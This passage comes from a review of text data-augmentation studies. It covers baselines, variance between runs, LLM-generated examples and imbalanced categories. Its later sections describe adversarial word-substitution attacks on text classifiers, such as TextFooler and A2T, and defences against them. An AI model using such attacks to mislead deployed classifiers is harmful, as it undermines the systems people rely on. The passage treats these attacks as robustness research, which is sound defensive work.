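| Equal tuning trials | As many settings tried without augmentation as with it | Whether the augmented model had more chances of a lucky score |
| Copy baseline | 11 copies of each original for 5 epochs | Whether the extra training explains the gain |
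| Real-data baseline | 100 originals and 1,000 other genuine examples | How much new information could have helped |

The copy baseline also uses 5,500 training examples, but the added ones are duplicates. If an augmentation method doesn't beat this baseline, its edits have produced no measurable gain. The real-data baseline is usually a target, since researchers turn to automatic augmentation when they can't afford more labelled examples.

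### Re-tuned baselines and copied examples

Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, applied all of these controls except a strict count of tuning trials. They fine-tuned BERT on five datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), TREC (questions), SNIPS (short commands to a voice assistant), and two versions of a collection of tweets. One version has labels for whether a tweet is ironic, and the other also has labels for the type of irony.

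They first retrained BERT without augmentation. Training stops when the validation score has not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience. Wei and Zou used a patience of 3 for EDA, and an earlier study by Piedboeuf and Langlais used 5 to 20. The new study used 50, searched for the best learning rate (the size of each update) and tried label smoothing. The table compares the new scores with those in earlier papers, all without augmentation. The first three published scores come from Kumar, Ubani and their colleagues, and the rest from Piedboeuf and Langlais's earlier study.

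| Dataset | Published score | Re-tuned score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 52.9 | 60.6 | 7.7 |
| SNIPS | 48.6 | 66.8 | 18.2 |
| TREC | 79.4 | 91.6 | 12.2 |
| SST-2, 2023 study | 87.7 | 87.7 | 0 |
| Irony, 2023 study | 65.6 | 67.0 | 1.4 |
| Irony types, 2023 study | 42.4 | 43.9 | 1.5 |
| TREC, 2023 study | 81.0 | 84.5 | 3.5 |

Piedboeuf and Langlais put the gains at 2% to 10% in their text, but their figures range from 0 to 18 points. They report that these gains exceed those the earlier papers attributed to augmentation. They did not separately test longer training, the learning rate and label smoothing, so it is unclear which mattered most.

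Next, they trained BERT on 10 or 20 original examples with each of a dozen augmentation methods, running every experiment 15 times. The table gives averages over the five datasets. Each average combines accuracy on the two-category tasks with macro-F1 on the others. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, with all categories weighted equally.

| Training data added | 10 originals | 20 originals |
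|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Copies | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| EDA | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| AEDA | 50.5 | 56.2 |
| Back-translation | 48.8 | 57.4 |
| CBERT | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| GPT-3.5 paraphrases | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| GPT-3.5, new texts from a description | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-3.5, new texts from a description and 3 examples | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| Real examples | 66.1 | 70.7 |

With 10 originals, none of the older methods improved on the tuned baseline. With 20, EDA gained 1.2 points, but unedited copies gained 1.0, so the edits contributed almost nothing. Paraphrases by GPT-3.5 did no better than the older methods. Only generating new texts produced a clear gain. With three examples in the prompt (3-shot generation), it gained 9.6 points for 10 originals, compared with 15.0 from adding real data, and 4.9 points for 20 originals, compared with 14.1.

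The paper is inconsistent about how many examples each method added to these small sets. The text gives ten new examples per original, but the caption of the results table gives one. Ten is almost certainly right. At a ratio of one, 10 originals plus real data would make 20 real examples, which should score about the same as 20 originals without augmentation. But the 10 originals plus real data scored 66.1, and the 20 originals scored 56.6. The caption repeats the wording of another table, for 500 and 1,000 originals, where the ratio was one. In that table, 500 originals plus 500 more real examples scored 77.2, close to the 77.4 for 1,000 originals, as expected at that ratio.

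On these larger sets, no method except adding real data raised the average by more than half a point. Without augmentation, BERT scored 75.8 with 500 original examples and 77.4 with 1,000. It scored 75.4 and 77.5 with copies added, and 74.5 and 77.0 with 3-shot generation.

The small-data results also vary by task, which the averages don't show. Piedboeuf and Langlais compared 3-shot generation with copies in ten significance tests, one for each dataset and size. Generation won all six tests on film reviews, questions and commands, but lost all four on irony. With 10 originals, it even beat real data on film reviews, 87.7 to 82.3. For irony, GPT-3.5 wrote obvious sarcasm that didn't read like real tweets. One example was "Oh, how wonderful! Another day of unexpected surprises and setbacks."

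A copy baseline is especially useful when very different edits produce similar gains. In *Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025), simulated scanning errors raised BERT's average score over 12 datasets by 4.7%, compared with 6.7% for EDA and 6.3% for back-translation. On MNLI, accuracy rose from 42.8% to 53.9% with scanning errors and to 56.4% with back-translation. Misread letters provide little information about whether one sentence implies another, so additional training may account for much of both gains.

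### Validation data that a small project would not have

Experiments with 10 training examples often rely on hundreds of labelled validation examples, such as the 872 in SST-2. Piedboeuf and Langlais object that someone with only 10 labelled reviews would not have another 872, and if they did, they could train on them.

They therefore tested two other arrangements. In one, they used no validation data and trained for a random number of epochs between 50 and 150. In the other, they added all the validation examples to the training set and trained for 4 to 8 epochs.

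| Training data added | No validation data | Validation data used for training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 75.8 |
| Copies | 49.6 | 78.6 |
| EDA | 49.1 | 77.8 |
| Back-translation | 44.8 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5, 3-shot | 57.2 | 71.6 |
| Real examples | 68.8 | 82.4 |

Training on the validation examples helped far more than any augmentation method. It also caused 3-shot generation to lower the average by 4.2 points instead of raising it. Several older methods beat the unaugmented model in these tests, but adding copies of the training examples beat all of them when the training set was large. Extra passes over the data would be expected to help here because nobody had tuned the length of training.

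These findings apply to short English texts, tasks with equal numbers of examples per category, and one classifier, BERT. Piedboeuf and Langlais generated text with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. The results are strong evidence that earlier papers overstated the benefit of older methods in this setting, but they don't rule out a benefit for other tasks or for rare categories.

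### How much scores vary between runs

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce different scores. When researchers fine-tune BERT as a classifier, they add a final layer that starts with random values and shuffle the training examples. A number called the seed determines these random choices.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the large version of BERT 2,100 times on four datasets, changing only the random seeds. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.28 points on SST-2, which has 67,000 training examples. It was 6.9 points on RTE, an entailment dataset with 2,500 training examples, partly because some runs failed and did little better than always choosing the most common label. The starting values and the order of the examples contributed about equally to the variation.

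Consider an augmentation method that raises average accuracy on one dataset by 1.2 points. The researcher has run the classifier 15 times with augmentation and 15 times without, and the standard deviation is 2 points in both groups. The standard error of the difference, which estimates how far chance alone would typically move it, is

√(2²/15 + 2²/15) = 0.73 points

The gain is 1.2/0.73 = 1.64 standard errors. A *t*-test gives a *p*-value of about 0.11, meaning that a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 11% of the time if augmentation had no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.7. The researcher would need about 45 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.2 points.

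Pairing each augmented run with an unaugmented run that uses the same seed and original examples can help, because some of the random variation then affects both scores equally and cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between paired scores, the standard error falls to 0.52 and the *p*-value to about 0.04.

An average over several datasets is also more precise. With the same standard deviation on each of five datasets and independent runs, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.33 points, so EDA's 1.2-point average gain with 20 originals is probably not chance. But EDA beat copies by only 0.2 points, which is less than the standard error. A significant gain over the unaugmented model therefore doesn't show that the edits caused it.

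Results also vary with the choice of original examples, especially in small sets. Repeating the training on the same 10 reviews does not show how the method would perform on a different 10.

### Equal numbers of tuning trials

Researchers often try many settings and keep the best model, which favours whichever method had more attempts. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 10 runs will average 3.1 points above the mean, and the best of 20 will average 3.7. Dodge and colleagues found that the best of 625 runs on RTE scored 77.3% on the validation set, compared with a previously published 70.4% for the same model. The RTE validation set has only 277 examples, so the difference is 19 answers.

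Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, therefore gave each condition the same number of trials. They compared EDA, back-translation and no augmentation on six datasets, with training sets from 500 examples up to the full set of several thousand. For each condition, the procedure was:

1. Try 30 random combinations of settings, including the number of epochs, with three seeds each.
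2. Train the best combination with 20 seeds.
3. Keep the 10 runs with the best validation scores and average their test scores.

The table shows how many points augmentation added to accuracy. The first two rows are Wei and Zou's results for EDA on older networks, which Longpre and colleagues include for comparison.

| Model | 500 examples | 2,000 examples | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | +3.8 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
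| Convolutional network | +2.1 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.13 | +0.82 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.22 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

The figures for the three pretrained models are for the better of EDA and back-translation, so augmentation still had twice as many trials as the baseline, but it barely helped XLNet or RoBERTa. Much of BERT's average gain came from one dataset, MNLI. Without MNLI, every model's average gain was well below 1 point. Discarding the worst half of the runs removes failed runs, but it also hides any effect of augmentation on how often training fails.

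XLNet and RoBERTa had more pretraining than BERT. Longpre and colleagues suggest that pretraining already supplies the variety of language that augmentation is meant to add. They examined film reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly without augmentation but a recurrent network classified correctly only with it. These reviews contained unusual wording, such as "wanker goths are on the loose! run for your lives!" A sample of 100 had 206 words that appeared nowhere else in the data, compared with an average of 116 for random samples.

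*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that simple editing methods such as EDA often lower the performance of LLMs because they disrupt patterns the models have already learned.

### Tasks that depend on exact meaning

A positive film review usually stays positive after a random edit, but a small change can give two matching questions different meanings. Wang (2022), in *Random Text Perturbations Work, but not Always*, tested random edits on pairs of questions that a model had to classify as matching or not. The edits were EDA's four operations and a fifth that combines them. The table shows average accuracy for three small networks without pretraining.

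| Original training pairs | Chinese, no augmentation | Chinese, random edits | English, no augmentation | English, random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 62.0% | 61.7% | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| 50,000 | 66.3% | 67.6% | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| 100,000 | 68.8% | 71.3% | 72.5% | 72.3% |
| 150,000 | – | – | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| Full set | 73.8% | 75.9% | 77.2% | 77.9% |

The edits hurt when data was scarce and helped when it was plentiful, the reverse of Wei and Zou's pattern. Wang suggests that a model needs enough genuine pairs to cope with wrongly labelled ones. But every model trained for 3 epochs, so those with augmented data also had more updates. This extra training could explain the gains on the larger sets, and testing that would require a copy baseline. The losses on small sets are harder to explain this way, since copies did little or no harm on average in Piedboeuf and Langlais's tests.

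In *FlipDA*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) found similar harm in much larger pretrained models. They used eight difficult tasks, including entailment and question answering, with only 32 training examples per task. DeBERTa, which has over a billion parameters, averaged 77.4 without augmentation. All seven existing augmentation methods they tested lowered this average, including synonym replacement (76.2), back-translation (76.4) and EDA (75.1).

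They traced part of the harm to wrong labels. In one entailment example, the premise reported a case of rabies in Newfoundland and the hypothesis was "A case of rabies was confirmed". EDA deleted "rabies" from the premise but kept the label "entailment". The researchers then corrected EDA's examples for one task, RTE, by hand:

| Training data for DeBERTa | Accuracy on RTE |
|---|---|
| Originals only | 82.0% |
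| Originals and EDA examples | 77.4% |
| Wrongly labelled EDA examples replaced with originals | 80.8% |
| Wrongly labelled EDA examples given the correct label | 83.4% |

The paper's own method, FlipDA, looks for edits that change the correct answer. It first trains a classifier on the originals. It hides some words in each original, has the language model T5 fill the gaps, and keeps the new text that the classifier most confidently assigns to each label. Finally, it retrains the classifier on the originals and the new texts. This raised DeBERTa's average from 77.4 to 80.2.

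In a test on six of the tasks, the average was 74.7 without augmentation, 74.3 with label-preserving examples, 76.7 with label-changing examples and 78.6 with both. The label-preserving examples also added training but didn't raise the average, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain FlipDA's gain. However, the comparison used fixed settings from earlier work, so it doesn't show how a fully tuned baseline would perform.

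### Back-translations as unlabelled text

Shi and Lipani (2023), in *Rethink the Effectiveness of Text Data Augmentation*, report a more favourable result. They trained RoBERTa-large on seven tasks with 16 examples per category, and back-translated each example once through German and once through Russian. Every fine-tuning run lasted 1,000 updates of eight examples each, so augmentation didn't lengthen fine-tuning. They tried three fine-tuning methods on each task, which gave 21 comparisons.

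Back-translations used as extra labelled examples improved the score in 11 of the 21 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Shi and Lipani also used them to continue RoBERTa's pretraining, training it to predict hidden words in the new texts before fine-tuning. This improved the score in 18 comparisons. The average score was 74.9 without augmentation, 75.5 with back-translations as labelled data and 77.0 with continued pretraining.

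The largest gain was on MPQA, where the task is to label short phrases as positive or negative. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 75.3% under standard fine-tuning. But each figure is an average of only five runs, and the standard deviation without augmentation was 12.6 points, so the smaller but more consistent gains elsewhere are better evidence that augmentation helps.

A model that gets continued pretraining is trained more than one that doesn't, even if both get the same number of fine-tuning updates. Shi and Lipani cite earlier findings that continued pretraining helps even with a few hundred unlabelled texts. Their results support using the method, but to show that the new wording from back-translation caused the gain, Shi and Lipani would have needed to compare it with continued pretraining on the original texts alone.

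### What LLM-written examples add and cost

LLMs write more varied text than older augmentation methods but cost more. In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024) ran 267,300 fine-tunings to find out when LLMs are worth the extra cost. They used six datasets, three classifiers and 5 to 100 original examples per category. They also compared full fine-tuning with QLoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original model fixed and trains a small number of added parameters.

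The main comparison was between LLM paraphrases, from GPT-3.5 or Llama 3, and the most successful older method, which uses BERT to insert words that fit the context. Each test compared two sets of 10 runs. The published counts appear to include every tie twice. Most datasets should have 42 tests (seven training sizes × three samples of originals × two LLMs), but the results add up to 42 only when the number of ties is halved, so the table shows the halved numbers.

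| Classifier and training | LLM paraphrases better | No clear difference | BERT insertions better |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full | 101 | 119 | 8 |
| DistilBERT, full | 90 | 128 | 10 |
| RoBERTa, full | 51 | 152 | 25 |
| BERT, QLoRA | 70 | 95 | 63 |
| DistilBERT, QLoRA | 100 | 73 | 55 |
| RoBERTa, QLoRA | 49 | 107 | 72 |

The LLM's advantage was smallest with RoBERTa, which was usually the most accurate classifier. The advantage also shrank with more data. With 5 to 20 originals per category and full fine-tuning, LLM paraphrases typically raised accuracy by 2% to 11% relative to BERT insertions. With 30 or more originals, the range was 0.5% to 4%, and BERT insertions gave higher accuracy more often.

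For each method, Cegin and colleagues selected the number of variants per original that gave the most accurate classifier. They chose from the same options for both methods, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but a user who had to choose the number in advance would probably get lower accuracy from either. The study was also a poor test of back-translation, since about 80% of the back-translated outputs were duplicates.

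They estimated the cost of making 15 variants of each of 100 originals per category:

| Method | Time | Cost | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT insertions | 40 minutes | $0.30 | 0.047 kg |
| Back-translation | 47 minutes | $3 | 0.09 kg |
| LLM paraphrases | 70 minutes | $5 | 0.13 kg |

The LLM cost about 16 times as much as BERT insertions, but the difference was less than $5. At the $0.60 per new question that Khashabi and colleagues assumed, $5 would buy eight human-written questions. Price is therefore a weak reason to reject an LLM for a single small dataset, though it matters more for large collections or repeated experiments. Prices and models have changed since 2024.

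*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM-written examples with real ones. Llama 3 70B wrote up to 200 examples per category in 11 languages, guided by 10 real examples in each prompt, and the researchers ran each experiment 20 times. The generated examples matched human-labelled ones only when data was very scarce. As the sets grew, real examples continued to help but generated ones soon stopped helping, which the researchers attribute to the generated texts' lower variety.

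They also had the LLM classify the test examples itself, a baseline that many augmentation papers omit. With as few as 50 generated examples, the smaller models beat Llama 3 70B on average. But on sentiment classification in English and German, a small model fine-tuned on generated reviews scored about 5 points below the LLM. For that task, it would be better to use the LLM directly if running it on every input is practical.

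### When categories are unequal

Piedboeuf and Langlais used equal numbers of examples per category in their tests, but many real datasets have a few common categories and many rare ones. Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, compared 11 methods on seven datasets, some with very unequal category sizes. In a sample of 5,000 comments labelled with 28 emotions, the largest category was over 500 times the size of the smallest. The classifier was DistilBERT, and each result is an average of five runs.

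EmbSMOTE was the strongest method overall. It picks a point between the sentence vectors of two texts in the same category and adds the real training text nearest to that point. Every added example therefore repeats an original, so EmbSMOTE is close to a baseline that copies training texts, except that it selects which texts to repeat.

On the dataset with 28 emotions, macro-F1 was 18.2 without augmentation and 29.2 with EmbSMOTE. AEDA, which inserts random punctuation, scored 28.4, and the six established LLM methods scored between 20.3 and 25.7. Over all seven datasets, those six methods beat EmbSMOTE in 2 of 42 tests and lost to it in 24. LLM-generated examples were usually no better than repeated real ones, and often worse.

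The 11-point gain over no augmentation is less informative. All models trained for 3 epochs, so the unaugmented one processed 15,000 examples and the others about 30,000. Inoshita concludes that augmentation helps because it preserves the structure of the categories. To support that, the study would also need an unaugmented model trained for 6 epochs.

On a 13-category version of the emotion dataset, the best method changed with the size of the training set. CIEGAD is an LLM method that groups similar texts and writes new ones to fit between or around them. The table shows macro-F1, with standard deviations in brackets.

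| Original examples | EmbSMOTE | AEDA | CIEGAD | LLM paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.4 (2.3) | 5.9 (1.8) | 7.9 (2.8) | 4.7 (0.2) |
| 1,000 | 18.4 (2.4) | 14.7 (1.6) | 20.0 (2.5) | 13.4 (0.9) |
| 2,000 | 39.4 (0.4) | 38.2 (0.9) | 38.0 (1.6) | 26.2 (1.8) |
| 5,000 | 59.7 (0.7) | 59.6 (1.0) | 52.1 (1.7) | 56.0 (0.8) |

CIEGAD led with 500 and 1,000 examples, and EmbSMOTE with 2,000 and 5,000. With five runs each, EmbSMOTE's 7.6-point lead at 5,000 is about nine standard errors, which is strong evidence that CIEGAD falls behind with more data. CIEGAD's 1.6-point lead at 1,000 is only about one standard error, and its lead at 500 is smaller still, so the evidence that it wins with little data is weak, although that claim fits the findings of Cegin and colleagues and of Pecher and colleagues. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) also studied emotion classification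 and, according to Inoshita's summary, found that back-translation and paraphrasing can match or beat texts that an LLM writes without examples.

Inoshita's main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small LLM from 2024. Replacing it with Qwen3 8B raised CIEGAD's score on the 28 emotions from 22.9 to 28.1, not significantly different from EmbSMOTE's 29.2. The quality of the LLM therefore matters on the most imbalanced data, and a much stronger one might do better than either.

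## Testing whether augmentation makes a model more robust

An augmentation method that leaves clean accuracy unchanged may still be worth using if it makes a model harder to mislead. A classifier trained on "a smart, swet adn playful romantic comedy", labelled positive, should do better on other misspelled reviews. But it may learn only that "swet" means "sweet", or that swapped letters don't affect the label, and remain as sensitive to synonyms as before. Similarly, training Belinkov and Bisk's translation systems on keyboard typos barely helped them with swapped letters.

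### Adversarial training as a loop

The simplest way to train on attack texts is to do it once. The researcher attacks a finished model, adds the texts that fooled it to the training set with their original labels, and trains a new model. The new model has weaknesses of its own, which texts aimed at the old one may miss. Adversarial training can instead repeat the attack as the model changes. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, use this procedure:

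1. Train the model on the original examples for one epoch.
2. Shuffle the training set and attack the current model on one example after another, until the successful attack texts equal 20% of the training set or the examples run out.
3. Train for one epoch on the originals and the new attack texts.
4. Discard the attack texts and return to step 2, for three rounds in all.

Training minimises the average of *L*(*x*, *y*) + *α* · *L*(*x*ₐ, *y*), where *L* is the loss, *x* an original text, *x*ₐ its attacked version and *y* the label they share. Yoo and Qi set *α* to 1, which gives both parts equal weight.

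An attack used to augment training data has to be fast. TextFooler took almost five hours to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, so one pass over the 20,000 training reviews would take about four days. Yoo and Qi's attack, A2T, took 100 minutes for the same 1,000 reviews. Like TextFooler, A2T takes its substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, but it ranks all the words from a single gradient calculation instead of deleting each in turn, and it checks sentence similarity with a smaller model.

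### Reading a train-by-test grid

Suppose training on texts altered by a synonym attack raises a sentiment classifier's accuracy under that attack from 20% to 45%. The invented figures below show what else a researcher must measure before calling the classifier more robust. The last three training sets are the same size, and the random swaps change the same share of words as the attack.

| Training data | Unaltered reviews | Synonym attack | Misspelling attack |
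|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 92% | 20% | 30% |
| Originals and copies | 92% | 22% | 31% |
| Originals and random synonym swaps | 92% | 32% | 32% |
| Originals and attack texts | 90% | 45% | 31% |

Of the 25-point gain under the synonym attack, 2 points come from extra training, 10 from seeing any synonyms at all, and the other 13 from using a search to pick the harmful ones. The classifier is hardly better against misspellings, so it has become more robust to synonym changes but not in general. It has also lost 2 points on unaltered reviews.

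These figures are meaningful only if the researcher runs the attack again on each model. Reusing the texts that fooled the original model makes almost any retrained model look better, because the attack tailored those texts to the original. Even a second classifier trained on the same data with a different random seed would probably classify some of them correctly.

Yoo and Qi tested a BERT trained with A2T in two ways, both using TextFooler, which they had not used in training. For each dataset, they gave the model 1,000 TextFooler texts that had fooled an ordinary BERT. They also ran TextFooler again on the new model.

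| Dataset | Old attack texts now classified correctly | New attack's success, ordinary BERT | New attack's success, BERT trained with A2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.0% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| Yelp | 87.2% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| Film-review sentences | 57.6% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| SNLI | 42.0% | 97.5% | 92.2% |

On Yelp, the retrained model classified 87% of the old texts correctly, but a new attack succeeded slightly more often than before retraining. Alzantot and colleagues' sentiment model showed the same pattern in 2018.

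### Retraining on TextFooler's texts

Jin and colleagues reported that training on TextFooler's attack texts made models harder to attack. Morris and colleagues tested this on film-review sentences. From 9,595 training sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 successful attack texts, and their stricter version produced 825. They fine-tuned BERT for 10 epochs on the original sentences alone and on the originals plus each set of attack texts, with five seeds per training set. They then ran both attacks against the resulting models on 1,000 test sentences.

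Training on either set of attack texts did not change robustness significantly. TextFooler's set slightly lowered clean accuracy, while the stricter set slightly raised it. Wrong labels are a likely cause of the drop, because TextFooler often changes a sentence's meaning.

Robustness varied widely between seeds, and even between epochs. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model per training set and seen an improvement by chance. With so much variation and only five runs per set, Morris and colleagues' own experiment could also have missed a modest gain.

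### Gains from a cheaper attack

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets, with three runs each. They also tried A2T-MLM, a variant that takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions. Their baselines were back-translation and SSMBA, which masks random words and fills the gaps with a language model. Both baselines added about as many texts as the attacks did. The table shows attack success rates against BERT on IMDB, in percent, with clean accuracy in the last column.

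| Texts added in training | A2T | A2T-MLM | TextFooler | PWWS | Particle swarm | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 | 76.6 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 43.8 | 94.0 |
| A2T | 12.7 | 61.7 | 66.0 | 70.9 | 16.5 | 94.5 |
| A2T-MLM | 34.5 | 48.3 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 29.9 | 93.1 |
| SSMBA | 29.5 | 59.6 | – | – | – | 93.9 |
| Back-translation | 33.1 | 68.8 | – | – | – | 94.0 |

Training with A2T protected BERT best against A2T itself, but it also helped against PWWS and particle swarm, which take their substitutes from WordNet and HowNet respectively. This is good evidence that the robustness extends beyond the training attack, at least to other word substitutions.

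The evidence for adversarial training in particular is weaker. SSMBA and back-translation both helped more against A2T than training with A2T-MLM did, and SSMBA helped slightly more against A2T-MLM than training with A2T did. Training on reworded text of any kind may therefore account for much of the protection against unfamiliar attacks. To test this, Yoo and Qi would have needed to run TextFooler, PWWS and particle swarm on the models trained with SSMBA and back-translation too.

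A2T-MLM lowered clean accuracy on all four datasets, by 2.4 points on SNLI. Yoo and Qi suspect that wrong labels are the cause here too. Adding more attack texts did not help either. On IMDB, they tested amounts up to 100% of the training set's size, and BERT was most robust at 20%.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies largely agree where they overlap. Morris and colleagues tested only film-review sentences. On that dataset, Yoo and Qi found that A2T training lowered TextFooler's success rate against BERT by one point, which could easily be chance with 1,000 inputs. Their clearest gains came on full-length IMDB reviews.

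The two studies disagree about strict attacks. On film-review sentences, Yoo and Qi's A2T training cut the A2T attack's success rate from 20.9% to 13.2%, whereas training on Morris and colleagues' strict texts gave no measurable protection against their strict attack. Yoo and Qi attacked the current model again before each epoch, aiming for about 1,700 texts each time, while Morris and colleagues used one fixed set of 825. Either difference could matter, but neither study tested them separately. Strict attacks may also be easier to defend against through training because they allow few substitutes. TextFooler's looser limits allow far more substitutes than the training texts cover.

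### Defences under common limits

The limits on attacks often differ between papers on defences. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven defences for BERT under the same limits. An attack could at most try 50 synonyms per word, change 30% of the words in a news text or 10% in a film review, and query the model 50 times per word of text. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The TextFooler and BERT-Attack columns show accuracy under those attacks.

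| Defence | News, clean | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Attack texts added | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
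| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |

Adding attack texts to the training data doubled accuracy under TextFooler on news but barely changed accuracy under BERT-Attack on IMDB. This method also requires the defender to know the attack in advance.

FreeLB alters the word vectors inside the model instead of the words. It adds a small vector to them, adjusts that vector over several steps to raise the loss, and trains the model to answer correctly despite the change. Li, Xu and colleagues' version, FreeLB++, removes the limit on the vector's size and takes 30 steps on news and 10 on IMDB. FreeLB++ never trains on substituted words, so its protection against word substitution carries over from a different kind of perturbation. But each step requires another pass through the model, and the undefended BERT got no comparable extra training.

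SAFER makes many copies of the input, randomly replacing words with synonyms from a list, and averages the model's predictions over them. In the main comparison, the defences and the attacks used synonym lists built from different embeddings. When the defences used the attacks' list instead, SAFER's accuracy on news under the TextFooler attack rose from 31.8% to 46.6%, and two other defences gained 11 and 16 points. An evaluation that gives attack and defence the same synonyms therefore mostly measures protection against known edits. Even the separate lists overlapped heavily, so the lower figures may also overstate protection against unfamiliar synonyms.

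SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler rose to 78.6% when it counted the copies' votes instead of averaging their probabilities. The votes are often nearly unanimous, so they give the attack little information beyond the predicted label. Harmful edits become harder to find but may still exist, so a hard-label attack would be a fairer test.

### More kinds of test edit

All these attacks replace or misspell words. RobTest, the toolkit that Chen and colleagues built for their 2023 paper, covers eight kinds of edit:

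- Three change characters, through typos, look-alike letters and spellings that sound the same.
- Three change words, through synonyms, other words that fit the context and different inflections, such as "watched" for "watch".
- Two work on the whole sentence, by changing its syntax or adding an irrelevant statement such as "True is not False."

RobTest makes at least 100 altered versions of each input at each of several edit rates. Chen and colleagues had people check the output of three ordinary attacks and found that only 20% to 32% of the texts were valid. Heavier edits were usually less valid, so RobTest gives them less weight. Starting from the heaviest rate, it calculates

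*V*ₜ = 0.5 *V*ₜ₋₁ + 0.5 *θ*ₜ

where *θ*ₜ is the model's score at rate *t* and *V*₁ = *θ*₁. With four rates, the lightest counts for half of the final score and the two heaviest for an eighth each.

RoBERTa's scores differed widely between the eight kinds of edit, so a good result on inflections is weak evidence that a model can handle typos. The larger of two RoBERTa models did better on all eight. RobTest can also generate training data, but the paper doesn't test whether training on that data makes a model more robust.

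### Tests on familiar edits in 2026

*CDAE* (Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three edits for training and testing: replacing content words with WordNet synonyms, deleting them, and masking them. The method keeps BERT fixed and adds a small network that compresses BERT's sentence vector from 768 numbers to 128. Training pulls the vectors of a sentence and its altered version together and pushes those of different sentences apart. It also teaches the network to rebuild BERT's vector for the original sentence from the altered version.

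In the test, the program had to find the original of each altered sentence among 3,000 candidates. With 90% of the content words masked, CDAE found 66% of the originals, compared with 16% for the best of three existing encoders. With 90% replaced by synonyms, the gap was only 90% to 84%. The results barely varied over six seeds, so chance doesn't explain CDAE's lead. However, Heydari and colleagues did not train the existing encoders on these edits or test CDAE on typos or paraphrases. They also did not check whether the compressed vectors still work for any practical task, the equivalent of measuring clean accuracy.

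In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models as large as Mistral 7B for summarisation. They used LoRA, which keeps the original model fixed and trains small added matrices. A summary of an altered article can be right overall but wrong about one number. Their method, S²R², therefore compares the model's outputs for clean and altered articles segment by segment and puts extra weight on the largest changes. It also limits the growth of the added matrices.

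On news articles, altered inputs lowered S²R²'s summary score by an average of 0.12%, compared with 0.64% for SMART, an earlier method also trained with LoRA. The paper describes this as an 81% reduction. But in the S²R² average, gains under one kind of edit appear to cancel losses under another. Without that cancellation, the figures are 0.26% and 0.65%, a reduction of 60%. On a second news dataset, XSum, SMART's score fell less than S²R²'s.

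The training edits appear to be the same kinds as the test edits. The results tables show only changes relative to each model's own clean score, so a method that wrote worse summaries throughout could still look robust. The tables also include no model with ordinary fine-tuning. S²R² held up better than SMART when the researchers trained on news and tested on medical articles, but that comparison did not test new kinds of edits.

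### A robot trained on rephrased instructions

*Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) studies π0, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned π0 on several phrasings of each instruction to make it less sensitive to wording. Watts and Cui found that this raised its success on naturally phrased requests by 20% in relative terms.

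Changing one word still caused large swings in success. In simulation, the robot succeeded 69% of the time when told that the "purple eggplant goes on the sponge", but 8% of the time without the word "purple". On another task, adding "purple" lowered success by 30 points, so no simple rule about colours would fix both.

The 61-point swing is a worst case, because Watts and Cui searched many phrasings to find it. With 72 runs for each phrasing, it is far too large to be due to chance. Some smaller swings probably are due to chance, since Watts and Cui did not correct for multiple comparisons. For a second model, π0.5, they tested 426 pairs of phrasings and estimate that about 21 would look significant by chance. Averages give a better idea of ordinary use. Over 12 tasks, π0 succeeded 36% of the time with the standard instructions and 23% with instructions that volunteers wrote in their own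 words.

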